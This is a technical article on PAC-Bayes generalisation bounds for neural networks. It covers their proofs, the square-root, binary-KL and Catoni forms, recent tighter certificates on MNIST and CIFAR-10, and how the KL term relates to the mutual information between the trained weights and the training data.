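# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds and the information that learned weights hold about their training data

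## Training error, true error and what a bound promises

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems from statistical learning theory, which studies when a machine learning system will do as well on new data as on training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. "Bayes" refers to a pair of probability distributions over models, one fixed before training and one reached after it. A PAC-Bayes bound caps the error on new data at the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. With the best possible starting distribution, the average of that distance over training sets equals the information that the trained weights hold about their training data.

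Neural networks are the main reason for the current interest in these theorems. They often have many more parameters than training examples, and the older theorems usually give no useful bound for such models.

### Errors and samples

The predictions of an image classifier depend on its weights w, the list of numbers that training adjusts. A loss function scores each prediction, and the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training set S consists of n examples, each an input with its correct label. The training error, L_S(w), is the average loss on S. The true error, L_D(w), is the expected loss on a new example from D, the distribution that produced the training data. The generalisation gap is L_D(w) − L_S(w). Because D is unknown, practitioners can't compute the true error, so they report a test error, which estimates it from examples kept out of training.

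The theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from D and that new examples also come from D. The first assumption fails if a set of 60,000 images contains ten copies each of 6,000 images, and the set then provides only as much evidence as the 6,000 originals. The second fails in an example from Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, where a language model is trained on the Wall Street Journal and then applied to tweets. Its accuracy may collapse, and a bound computed on the newspaper text would not reflect the drop.

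### One model, fixed before the data

Suppose first that someone fixes a single model and only then collects the n examples. The model's losses on them are independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is the true error, so the training error behaves like the share of heads in n flips of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading that share can be. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

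L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it in a few lines, and the same steps come back in the proofs of the PAC-Bayes bounds themselves. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tn(L_D − L_S)) over training sets is at most exp(nt²/8); this is Hoeffding's lemma, and it uses both the independence and the range of the losses. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level) then gives

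P( L_D − L_S > s ) ≤ exp( nt²/8 − nts ).

The right side is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives the inequality. If the loss ranges from 0 to C instead of 0 to 1, the square-root term is multiplied by C.

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.005, or half a percentage point. A model with a training error of 2% would therefore get a certificate of 2.5%, which is an upper bound on its true error at 95% confidence. The confidence level refers to the random draw of the training data, because the true error of a fixed model is a fixed number. The procedure gives a false certificate for at most one training set in twenty.

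Training chooses the model by looking at the data, and Seldin gives an example where this makes the training error badly misleading. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n of them, and the candidate models are all possible tables from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some table fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the table's predictions for the rest are only guesses, so the true error is at least a quarter. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each table separately, so only a small fraction of samples make any given table look much better than it is. But those samples differ from table to table, and picking the table with the lowest training error favours one that the observed sample makes look too good.

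Held-out data avoid this problem because the model is chosen without them, so it can be treated as fixed when its error on them is measured. A test set of 10,000 examples gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is hard to beat. A bound computed from the training data is still useful, partly because holding out examples leaves fewer for training, and partly because a good test score doesn't explain why the gap between training error and true error is small.

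### Many models at once

The standard repair is to demand that the inequality hold for every candidate at the same time. Let there be M candidates. Each has a gap above s with probability at most exp(−2ns²), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. So the probability that any candidate at all has a gap above s is at most M exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ gives the union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all M models together,

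L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + sqrt( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

The guarantee covers each of the M models, so it holds however the learner picks among them. Covering more models loosens the bound only slightly at first. At n = 60,000 and 95% confidence, the term is 0.9 percentage points for a thousand candidates and 1.2 for a million.

This bound can be useless for neural networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. It had one hidden layer of 600 units and about 470,000 weights, and its test error was 1.8%. Stored as 32-bit numbers, those weights can take 2 to the power 15,040,000 different settings, so ln M is about 10.4 million. With 60,000 examples, the term is the square root of 10.4 million over 120,000, or about 9.3. An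 error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but gives no information about the error.

The term would be below 1 only if ln M were below 120,000, which is about 173,000 bits, or a little over a third of a bit per weight.

Counting weight settings is crude because many settings compute the same function. The classical refinement is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. It gives a bound for all models in the class, which is useful when n is much larger than the dimension. Dziugaite and Roy trained a small network on 55,000 images and reported that the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million. A sharper calculation would not make the bound useful, since the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of weights.

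### Networks that can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that the difficulty goes beyond loose arithmetic. They trained an image classifier with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on test images. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained it again. Training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy was 9.8%, about the level of random guessing.

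The architecture, the images and the training method were the same both times. So a bound that depends only on those things, and covers every model the network can represent, must allow for the memorising model's gap of 90 points and cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the model that generalised. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the best model in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. For a network that can match them perfectly, it is close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound trivial.

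Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the random labels also make it harder to save the approach by counting only the models that training actually reaches, because training did reach the memorising models. They add that none of this contradicts the classical theorems, which require a small model class for a guarantee over all possible data distributions. A model can do well on one particular distribution without that guarantee.

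Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases, including a linear classifier, in which gradient descent finds models with a test error of at most some small ε. Even when they restricted the class to those models, a two-sided uniform convergence bound could not get below 1 − ε. The cases are artificial and the result doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation, but they found that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in the same cases.

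### Charging for distance from a prior

The union bound splits the permitted failure probability δ equally among the M models, but the shares can be unequal. Seldin describes δ as a budget. If model w gets the share P(w)δ, where the numbers P(w) sum to at most 1, the same argument yields the term sqrt(ln(1/(P(w)δ))/(2n)). The larger a model's share, the tighter its guarantee. The shares must be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

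PAC-Bayes extends this idea by letting the learner spread its choice over many models instead of committing to one. The bound becomes looser the further that spread moves from the original shares. The definitions are easiest to see with only two models, A and B.

The **prior** P is a distribution over models chosen without looking at the examples on which the bound is computed. For example, it might give models A and B probability 0.5 each. The **posterior** Q is any distribution over models chosen after seeing the data. If A errs on 10% of the training examples and B on 20%, a learner might choose 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior need not follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) credits this freedom for the spread of PAC-Bayes into many parts of learning theory. The **randomised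 predictor** draws a new model from Q for each prediction. In this example, its training error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%.

The **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** measures the distance from prior to posterior. It is the expected log ratio of Q to P, with the expectation taken under Q:

KL(Q||P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Leaving the posterior at 0.5 and 0.5 would give a divergence of zero, and putting all the probability on A would give ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is never negative, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense because swapping the two distributions changes its value, in this example to 0.51 nats.

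In a PAC-Bayes bound, KL(Q||P) replaces ln M, apart from a small correction. The union bound is roughly the special case in which the prior is uniform over M models and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, which makes the KL divergence exactly ln M. Spreading the posterior over several models reduces the KL divergence. If a thousand models out of a million fit the data equally well, a posterior spread evenly over the thousand has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, compared with 13.8 for a posterior on just one of them. When the weights vary continuously, the posterior has to be spread out, because a smooth prior gives any single weight vector probability zero, and a posterior concentrated on that vector has infinite KL divergence from the prior.

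The bound holds for any prior, but it is small only when the prior already gave reasonable weight to models that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this as an objection to the versions of PAC-Bayes that work by compressing the network. They argue that such a bound explains good generalisation only if we also assume that the learning problem suits the prior. That seems right, and it means that much of the work in this field lies in choosing the prior.

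The last definition is **mutual information**, I(W;S), which measures how much the weights W reveal about the training set S. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of W and S and the product of their separate distributions. Suppose there are only two possible training sets, equally likely, and that the learner picks weights A with probability 0.9 after the first and weights B with probability 0.9 after the second. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, while the product of the separate distributions gives each 0.25. The mutual information is 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25), which is again 0.37 nats. It matches the KL figure above because the average of this learner's two posteriors is the even prior. A learner that ignored the data would have zero mutual information, and one that always picked A after the first set and B after the second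 would have ln 2 nats, or one bit.

### Where the method came from

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. According to *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023), the aim was to bring Bayesian ideas to PAC guarantees, which until then had held uniformly over a class of models, regardless of the learning algorithm. John Langford and Rich Caruana applied the method to neural networks with two hidden units in 2001. For some time after that, it was used mainly by specialists. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits its popularity for neural networks to Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 paper and to work by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in 2021.

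### Three kinds of guarantee

When the data and the weights are both random, "the gap is small" can mean several things, and Hellström and colleagues distinguish three. A guarantee **on average** limits the expected gap over all training sets and all draws of the weights. Information-theoretic research, such as the papers by Russo and Zou in 2016 and Xu and Raginsky in 2017, mostly proves guarantees of this kind, with bounds that grow with the mutual information between the training data and the weights. These guarantees are the easiest to derive, but they don't limit the gap for the particular training set used. An algorithm with no gap on 99 training sets out of 100 and a gap of 50 points on the last has an average gap of half a point.

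PAC-Bayes bounds usually hold **with high probability**, meaning for all but a fraction δ of training sets. Such a bound covers every posterior at once, so the learner can try many and keep the one with the best bound. It still limits only the average true error over weights drawn from the posterior. If the bound for a randomised predictor is 11%, some of the models in its posterior may be a good deal worse, though at most half of the posterior's probability can fall on models with a true error of 22% or more.

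A guarantee **for a single draw** concerns one training set and one set of weights, with the probability taken over both together. It comes closest to ordinary practice, where someone trains one network and then uses it. But it applies only to one rule for turning data into a posterior, fixed in advance, so it doesn't allow comparing posteriors afterwards.

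## How the PAC-Bayes bound is proved, and its main forms

The proof of a PAC-Bayes bound extends the argument for a single fixed model to a whole distribution of models. L_S(Q) and L_D(Q) denote the training error and true error of the randomised predictor, which are the averages of L_S(w) and L_D(w) over weights w drawn from the posterior Q. The proof below follows Alquier, who credits it to a preprint by Olivier Catoni. It has four steps, and the KL divergence appears only in the last.

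### The proof

Start with one fixed weight vector w and a positive number λ. Hoeffding's lemma, the inequality behind the single-model bound, gives

E_S[ exp( λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ),

where E_S is the average over training sets. The exponential makes large gaps count far more than small ones, so the inequality leaves little room for training sets on which w looks much better than it is.

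Next, average both sides over weights drawn from the prior P. The right side doesn't contain w, so it stays the same. The prior is the same for every training set, so the two averages on the left can trade places:

E_S[ M(S) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ), where M(S) = E_{w~P}[ exp( λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ) ].

M(S) is a single positive number for each training set. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ times its mean on at most a fraction δ of training sets. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

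ln M(S) ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

This inequality concerns weights drawn from the prior, and most of those are bad models that nobody would use. The last step carries it over to the posterior with a formula that Kullback knew for finite sets and that Donsker and Varadhan proved in general. For any bounded function h of the weights and any distribution Q,

E_{w~Q}[ h(w) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_{w~P}[ exp(h(w)) ].

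To see why, let G be the distribution that multiplies the prior probability of each w by exp(h(w)) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q||G) = KL(Q||P) − E_{w~Q}[ h(w) ] + ln E_{w~P}[ exp(h(w)) ],

and the left side is never negative. The two sides of the Donsker-Varadhan formula are equal when Q is G itself. Take the two models A and B from the previous section, with an even prior, and let h be 1 for A and 0 for B. The log term is then ln(0.5e + 0.5), or 0.62. The posterior with 0.9 on A has an average h of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.37, and the difference, 0.53, is below 0.62 as it should be. The distribution G puts 0.73 on A and reaches 0.62 exactly.

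Setting h(w) = λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)) and dividing by λ completes the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λ/(8n).

### What may depend on the data

The proof uses probability only when it applies Markov's inequality to M(S), which depends on the prior but not on any posterior. Once a training set has a small M(S), the Donsker-Varadhan formula applies to every posterior Q with no further probabilistic step. A learner can therefore compare any number of posteriors, and the search adds nothing to the bound beyond the KL divergence of the chosen posterior from the prior.

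The prior P cannot depend on the training set S, because the proof swaps the order of the averages over S and over weights drawn from P, and this is valid only if P is the same for every training set. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) makes the same point about a fixed "data-free" prior. If P changed with S, the average over weights could favour those that happened to do well on that sample, and Hoeffding's lemma covers only weights fixed in advance.

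In the student-ID example, suppose the prior puts all its probability on a table that fits the sample perfectly, and the posterior is the same distribution. The KL divergence and the training error are both zero, so with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the formula would cap the true error at about 4%, but the true error averages at least 25%. The proof requires the mean of M(S) to be at most exp(λ²/(8n)), but here it would be at least exp(λ/4), which is larger for every λ below 2n.

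Changing the Markov step gives the other two kinds of guarantee. The average of ln M(S) is at most the logarithm of the average of M(S). So averaging over training sets, with no appeal to Markov's inequality, gives a bound without a ln(1/δ) term:

E_S[ L_D(Q) ] ≤ E_S[ L_S(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ ] + λ/(8n).

For a single draw of weights w from Q, Alquier replaces the KL divergence with the log ratio of Q to P at w. The KL divergence is the average of that log ratio over Q, so the bound for a single draw can be looser than the bound for the average over Q.

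### Why λ comes first

The number λ acts as an exchange rate between training error and KL divergence. If λ is 100,000, lowering the training error by one percentage point is worth up to 1,000 nats. A small λ makes the KL term expensive, and a large one inflates the last term, λ/(8n). The best compromise is λ = sqrt(8n(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))), and it would give

L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + sqrt( (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

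The proof doesn't establish this bound, which is the union bound with ln M replaced by the KL divergence. The proof requires λ to be fixed before the data arrive, but the best λ depends on the KL divergence, which is known only after training. Each value of λ has its own collection of training sets on which the bound fails, with total probability up to δ. If λ is chosen after seeing the data, any of these collections can cause a failure, so the probability of failure can exceed δ.

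This mistake is easy to make. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) identifies two papers, from 2020 and 2021, whose proofs optimised λ after the data were drawn without accounting for that choice in the bound. Hellström and Durisi, who wrote one of them, corrected their proof in 2021.

The valid way to choose λ after seeing the data is to list candidate values in advance and split δ among them. Listing every whole number from 1 to n adds ln n to the KL term, or 11 nats for n = 60,000. Alquier describes a shorter list, the powers of e between 1 and n, which has twelve entries at that sample size and adds only 2.5 nats. If the best λ lies in this range, the closest entry differs from it by a factor of at most 1.65, which increases the sum of the two λ terms by at most 13%.

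### The square-root and binary-KL forms

Some forms of the bound have no λ at all. The oldest of them for general sets of models is McAllester's from 1999, which Alquier gives as

L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + sqrt( (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

Later work improved the constants, and the current version of this square-root form is

L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + sqrt( (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

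At n = 60,000, the overhead beyond KL(Q||P) and ln(1/δ) falls from about 36 nats to 6. This reduction matters little when the KL divergence is in the thousands, but it can matter a lot when the posterior stays close to the prior.

The square-root form has a more serious weakness, which it inherits from Hoeffding's lemma. The lemma treats every model as if its losses varied as much as the flips of a fair coin. A classifier that errs 3% of the time is a very lopsided coin, and its average over n flips fluctuates only about a third as much. Langford and Seeger dealt with this in 2001 by changing the way the gap is measured. For two error rates q and p, the binary KL divergence is

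kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the ordinary KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability p. Their bound, with Maurer's constants, is

kl( L_S(Q), L_D(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof needs only two changes. First, the exponent becomes n · kl(L_S(w), L_D(w)) instead of λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)), so there is no λ to fix in advance. Second, the exponential moment for a fixed w needs a new estimate. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* proves that this moment is at most 2√n and also gives a lower bound of √n, so a sharper estimate could gain little. After the Donsker-Varadhan step, the left side is the average of kl(L_S(w), L_D(w)) over Q, which is at least kl(L_S(Q), L_D(Q)) because kl is convex.

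The binary-KL bound is hard to interpret directly because the true error is inside a logarithm. The certificate is the largest p for which kl(L_S(Q), p) is at most the right side of the bound, and a computer can find it quickly by trying values. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q − p)², gives the square-root form from this bound, so the binary-KL form is never looser.

### The linear forms, and how λ comes free

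Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), contains a sharper bound that still has a λ:

L_D(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ/n) L_S(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ].

It has no ln(2√n) term, but the user must choose λ before seeing the data. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work with a simpler and somewhat looser relative, which they take from a 2013 tutorial by McAllester. For any β between 0 and 1, fixed in advance,

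L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q)/β + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

In this linear form, the KL divergence appears on its own, outside any square root or exponential, so its average over training sets is easy to handle and the prior that minimises that average has a simple form. For a fixed λ or β, the posterior that minimises such a bound is the Gibbs posterior, which weights the prior by an exponential of the training error.

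Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues removed the need to fix λ. They started from the binary-KL bound and applied the Donsker-Varadhan formula a second time, now to a pair of coins. For p above q, this gives

kl(q, p) = the largest value, over all λ > 0, of −ln( 1 − p(1 − exp(−λ/n)) ) − λq/n.

If the largest value is within the limit, so are all the others, and each rearranges into Catoni's bound for its own λ. Catoni's bound therefore holds for every λ at once with probability 1 − δ, so the learner can choose the best λ after training. In exchange, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2√n/δ), or slightly less with the constant they use. The two bounds are then equally tight, and differ mainly in which is easier to work with.

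### A case with 5,000 nats

Take n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a training error of 3% for the randomised predictor and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. A Gaussian posterior centred on the weights of a trained network can have a divergence of this order. The quantity that most of the forms share is

K = ( 5,000 + ln(2√60,000/0.05) ) / 60,000 = 5,009.2/60,000 = 0.0835.

The confidence level and the √n account for only 9 of the 5,009 nats. In the square-root form, the added term is the square root of K/2, or 20.4 percentage points, and the certificate is 23.4%. In the binary-KL form, kl(0.03, p) reaches 0.0835 at p = 0.154, so the certificate is 15.4%. Both calculations use the same data, posterior and prior, but the binary-KL certificate is eight points lower because that form makes better use of the small training error.

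Catoni's bound gives the same 15.4% at its best setting, λ = 1.77n. Guessing λ somewhat wrong in advance loosens the bound only slightly, to 17.0% at λ = n and 16.8% at λ = 3n, but λ = 0.1n gives 87%. The linear form with β = 1/2 gives 22.7%.

The best λ also determines how a training procedure that aims for a low certificate should trade training error against KL divergence. Near this solution, cutting training error by one percentage point offsets about 1,060 nats of extra KL divergence under the binary-KL form. Under the square-root form it offsets only about 490, so a learner that minimises the square-root bound stays closer to the prior than it should.

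### Closed formulas that come closer

Training by gradient descent is simplest with an explicit formula, and many papers have offered approximations to the binary-KL certificate. The most recent, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025), proves two formulas, RTS (refined Tolstikhin-Seldin) and TRP (tighter refined Pinsker). The table gives the certificates for the example above and for training errors of 0% and 50%. L stands for L_S(Q).

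| Form | Formula | L = 0% | L = 3% | L = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary KL | numerical inverse | 8.0% | 15.4% | 69.6% |
| Square root | L + sqrt(K/2) | 20.4% | 23.4% | 70.4% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, 2013 | L + 2K + sqrt(2LK) | 16.7% | 26.8% | 95.6% |
| Quadratic (Rivasplata and others, 2019) | L + K + sqrt(2LK + K²) | 16.7% | 22.3% | 88.4% |
| RTS | L + K + sqrt(2LK) | 8.3% | 18.4% | 87.2% |
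| TRP | L + (1−L)K + sqrt(2L(1−L)K + (1−L)²K²) | 16.7% | 21.8% | 75.0% |

RTS is always at least as tight as the Tolstikhin-Seldin and quadratic formulas, and it is close to exact when the training error is near zero. In that region the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, which helps with neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly. At a training error of 50%, the old square-root form is tighter than all the other formulas. TRP is always tighter than the quadratic formula, but whether it is tighter than the rest depends on both K and the training error. In this example it is the tightest of the explicit formulas only at training errors above about 73%. With K = 0.01 it is already the tightest at a training error of 10%, where it gives 15.2%, compared with 15.5% for RTS and 17.1% for the square-root form.

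Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had already proved the RTS inequality in 2023 by another route. García-Pérez and colleagues also propose minimising the exact binary-KL bound during training instead of using the formulas. This is possible because the certificate's gradient has a closed form, even though the certificate itself does not. They credit an earlier version of this idea to Germain and others in 2009 and think recent work had overlooked it.

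They tried three training objectives on MNIST, using small fully connected networks with 600 units per hidden layer and priors that used no data. The certificates at 97.5% confidence were 42.5% with the quadratic formula, 33.5% with RTS and 35.6% with the exact gradient. The randomised predictor from the RTS run had a test error of 16.3%, so even the best certificate was about twice the test error.

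Those runs minimised a smooth stand-in for the error rate. When the objectives instead tracked the error rate, the gap narrowed to 34.5% for the quadratic formula, 32.9% for RTS and 32.5% for the exact gradient. Once each objective had a tuned multiplier on its KL term, all three reached 31.5%. So on MNIST the main benefit of the better formulas is that practitioners don't have to tune that multiplier.

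The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%. Replacing the quadratic formula with the exact gradient lowered the certificate from 84% to 74% for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights, and from 82% to 76% for one with about 316,000 weights. Larger networks showed no gain, because training left the posterior equal to the prior. In 2025 the team described these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026), the conference version, narrows the claim to the first such bounds on the error rate whose priors use no data. The 74% certificate is valid but too loose for practical use.

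### How tight the bound can get on small samples

With 60,000 examples the ln(2√n) term is negligible, raising the certificate in the 5,000-nat case by about a hundredth of a percentage point. With 30 examples it adds 0.08 to K, about as much as 5,000 nats add at n = 60,000. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this looseness is avoidable in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*

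They used a general theorem by Germain and others from 2009. It works for any convex function Δ of the training error and the true error:

Δ( L_S(Q), L_D(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(I_Δ(n)/δ) ) / n,

where I_Δ(n) is a worst-case exponential moment. Choosing the binary KL for Δ gives the Langford-Seeger bound, with I at most 2√n. Another choice gives Catoni's bound, with I equal to 1. The search for the best bound of this type is thus a search for the best Δ.

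Foong and colleagues proved that no Δ fixed in advance can do better, on average over training sets, than the binary-KL bound with its ln(2√n) term deleted. A better choice of Δ can therefore gain at most the ln(2√n) term, and a larger improvement needs a different kind of proof. Their numerical searches, which trained a small neural network to represent Δ at n = 30, came close to this limit in the cases they tried. Their work leaves open whether the shortened bound is itself a valid theorem, a question Langford posed in 2002.

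The natural alternative to a PAC-Bayes bound is a plain test set, which gives a tighter bound than the theorem can. If a fixed classifier makes one mistake on 18 held-out examples, the exact binomial calculation bounds its true error at about 20% with 90% confidence. The Chernoff bound, which is the binary-KL bound for a single fixed model, gives 24%. The PAC-Bayes bound gives 35% even if the posterior equals the prior and the KL divergence is zero. Removing the ln(2√n) term would lower this to 24%, which is still looser than the exact binomial bound.

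Foong and colleagues then tested how much this matters when everything else is as favourable as possible. They generated 80,000 artificial classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and sample sizes of about 30 to 60. They trained one system on these tasks to choose the prior, the posterior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound, and another to choose a classifier for a test-set bound. They then averaged the bounds over 1,024 new tasks. The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the examples to build the prior, were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound but looser than the binomial test-set bound.

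The test-set bound was tighter, but at the same 40% split its classifier had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes one, because it had learned from only 12 of 30 examples. A practitioner with very little data may therefore have to choose between a better guarantee and a better model.

### Unbounded losses and dependent examples

The bounds so far assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the examples are independent. The proof uses both assumptions in its first step, which bounds the exponential moment for a fixed model. The later steps hold however that bound was obtained, so relaxing either assumption mainly requires another way to bound the moment.

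The usual loss for training classifiers and language models is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and it has no upper limit. Suppose instead that for every model and every t in some range, the average of exp(t(L_D(w) − loss)) over a single example is at most exp(ψ(t)) for a known function ψ. The same proof then gives

L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) )/(tn) + ψ(t)/t,

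with t in the role of λ/n. Losses between 0 and 1 have ψ(t) = t²/8, which returns the original bound. For losses that are never negative, a calculation in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* shows that a limit m on the average squared loss is enough, with ψ(t) = mt²/2. Very large losses do little harm here because they push the training error up, and the danger is a training error that is too low.

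We must again choose t before seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues got around this by sorting the possible outcomes into about n groups by the size of the KL divergence, choosing the best t for each group and taking a union bound. This adds a penalty of about 1 + ln n nats. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (Casado, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) optimises t exactly without a union bound, with a similar logarithmic penalty.

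Casado and colleagues also object to using a single ψ for all models, because it has to cover the worst of them. They compared versions of one image network on CIFAR-10. The variance of the loss was 3.6 after ordinary training, 2.2 after training with a penalty on large weights, and 12.6 for a network that had memorised random labels. A common ψ must allow for the memorising network even if the posterior puts no weight near it. Their bound lets ψ differ from model to model, but it requires more assumptions about each one.

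Independence is harder to give up, because it lets the exponential moment of an average of n losses split into a product of n factors. Dependent data need some other inequality. Alquier and Guedj proved bounds in 2018 that cover some dependent data and some heavy-tailed losses, but with a different divergence from KL and a worse dependence on δ than ln(1/δ). Other researchers replace Markov's inequality with Ville's 1939 version for sequences, and obtain bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. Such bounds suit a learner who receives examples one at a time and wants to stop when the bound is good enough. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that a union bound over sample sizes makes any existing PAC-Bayes bound hold at every sample size too. For example, giving sample size n the share δ/(n(n + 1)) adds about 22 nats to the ln(1/δ) term at n = 60,000.

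## The KL term as information that the weights hold about the data

The KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound reflects both how strongly the weights depend on the training data and how well the prior, chosen in advance, matches the trained weights. With only one training set, it's hard to tell how much each contributes. Averaging the divergence over training sets splits it exactly into the mutual information between the weights and the data and a second term that measures how poorly the prior matches the weights.

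### Splitting the average divergence

A learning algorithm here means a rule that produces a posterior Q_S for every possible training set S. Let Q̄ be the average of these posteriors over all the training sets of size n that the distribution D could produce. To draw weights from Q̄, one would collect a fresh training set, train on it, draw weights from the resulting posterior and then forget which training set it was. The log ratio inside the KL divergence splits into two parts:

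ln( Q_S(w)/P(w) ) = ln( Q_S(w)/Q̄(w) ) + ln( Q̄(w)/P(w) ).

Now average both sides over weights w drawn from Q_S, and then over training sets. The left side becomes the expected KL divergence from the prior. The part with Q_S/Q̄ becomes the mutual information, because the joint probability of S and w is the probability of S times Q_S(w), while the product of their separate probabilities is the probability of S times Q̄(w). The part with Q̄/P depends only on w, and weights drawn in this way follow Q̄ overall, so its average is KL(Q̄||P). The result is

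E_S[ KL(Q_S||P) ] = I(W;S) + KL(Q̄||P).

In the earlier example with two equally likely training sets, the learner picked model A with probability 0.9 after one set and model B with probability 0.9 after the other, so Q̄ gives each model probability 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If the prior gives A probability 0.8 and B 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.04 nats when the data favour A and 1.15 nats when they favour B, which averages to 0.59. This average exceeds the mutual information by 0.22 nats, which is exactly the KL divergence of Q̄ from the prior.

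A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So Q̄ is the prior with the smallest expected KL divergence, and it is called the **oracle prior**. It is a legitimate prior for a PAC-Bayes bound because it depends on D but not on the particular training set. For any other fixed prior P, the expected KL term exceeds the mutual information by KL(Q̄||P), so the KL term is, on average, an upper bound on the mutual information. On a single training set, the KL term can be smaller than the mutual information, as the divergence of 0.04 nats above was.

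Langford and Blum (2003), in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, had the core of this idea for countable sets of models. If a learner outputs a single model h, the KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(h)). They observed that its average is smallest when P(h) is the probability that the algorithm outputs h. They also noted that this prior minimises the average of a bound that is linear in the KL term, but for the square-root form it minimises only the average of the squared term. For example, with δ = 0.05 and a learner that chooses between two models and outputs one of them 90% of the time, the prior that minimises the average square-root term gives that model a probability of about 0.92 instead of 0.9.

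Computing the oracle prior requires knowing D, so Langford and Blum approximated it from the structure of the algorithm. Their prior splits its probability equally among the options open to the algorithm at each step. In one example, a greedy learner builds a model that predicts "yes" if any of a few chosen features is present. If the learner picks three of 100 features, their formula gives a KL term of at most 14 nats, compared with 69 under a uniform prior over models using any subset of the features.

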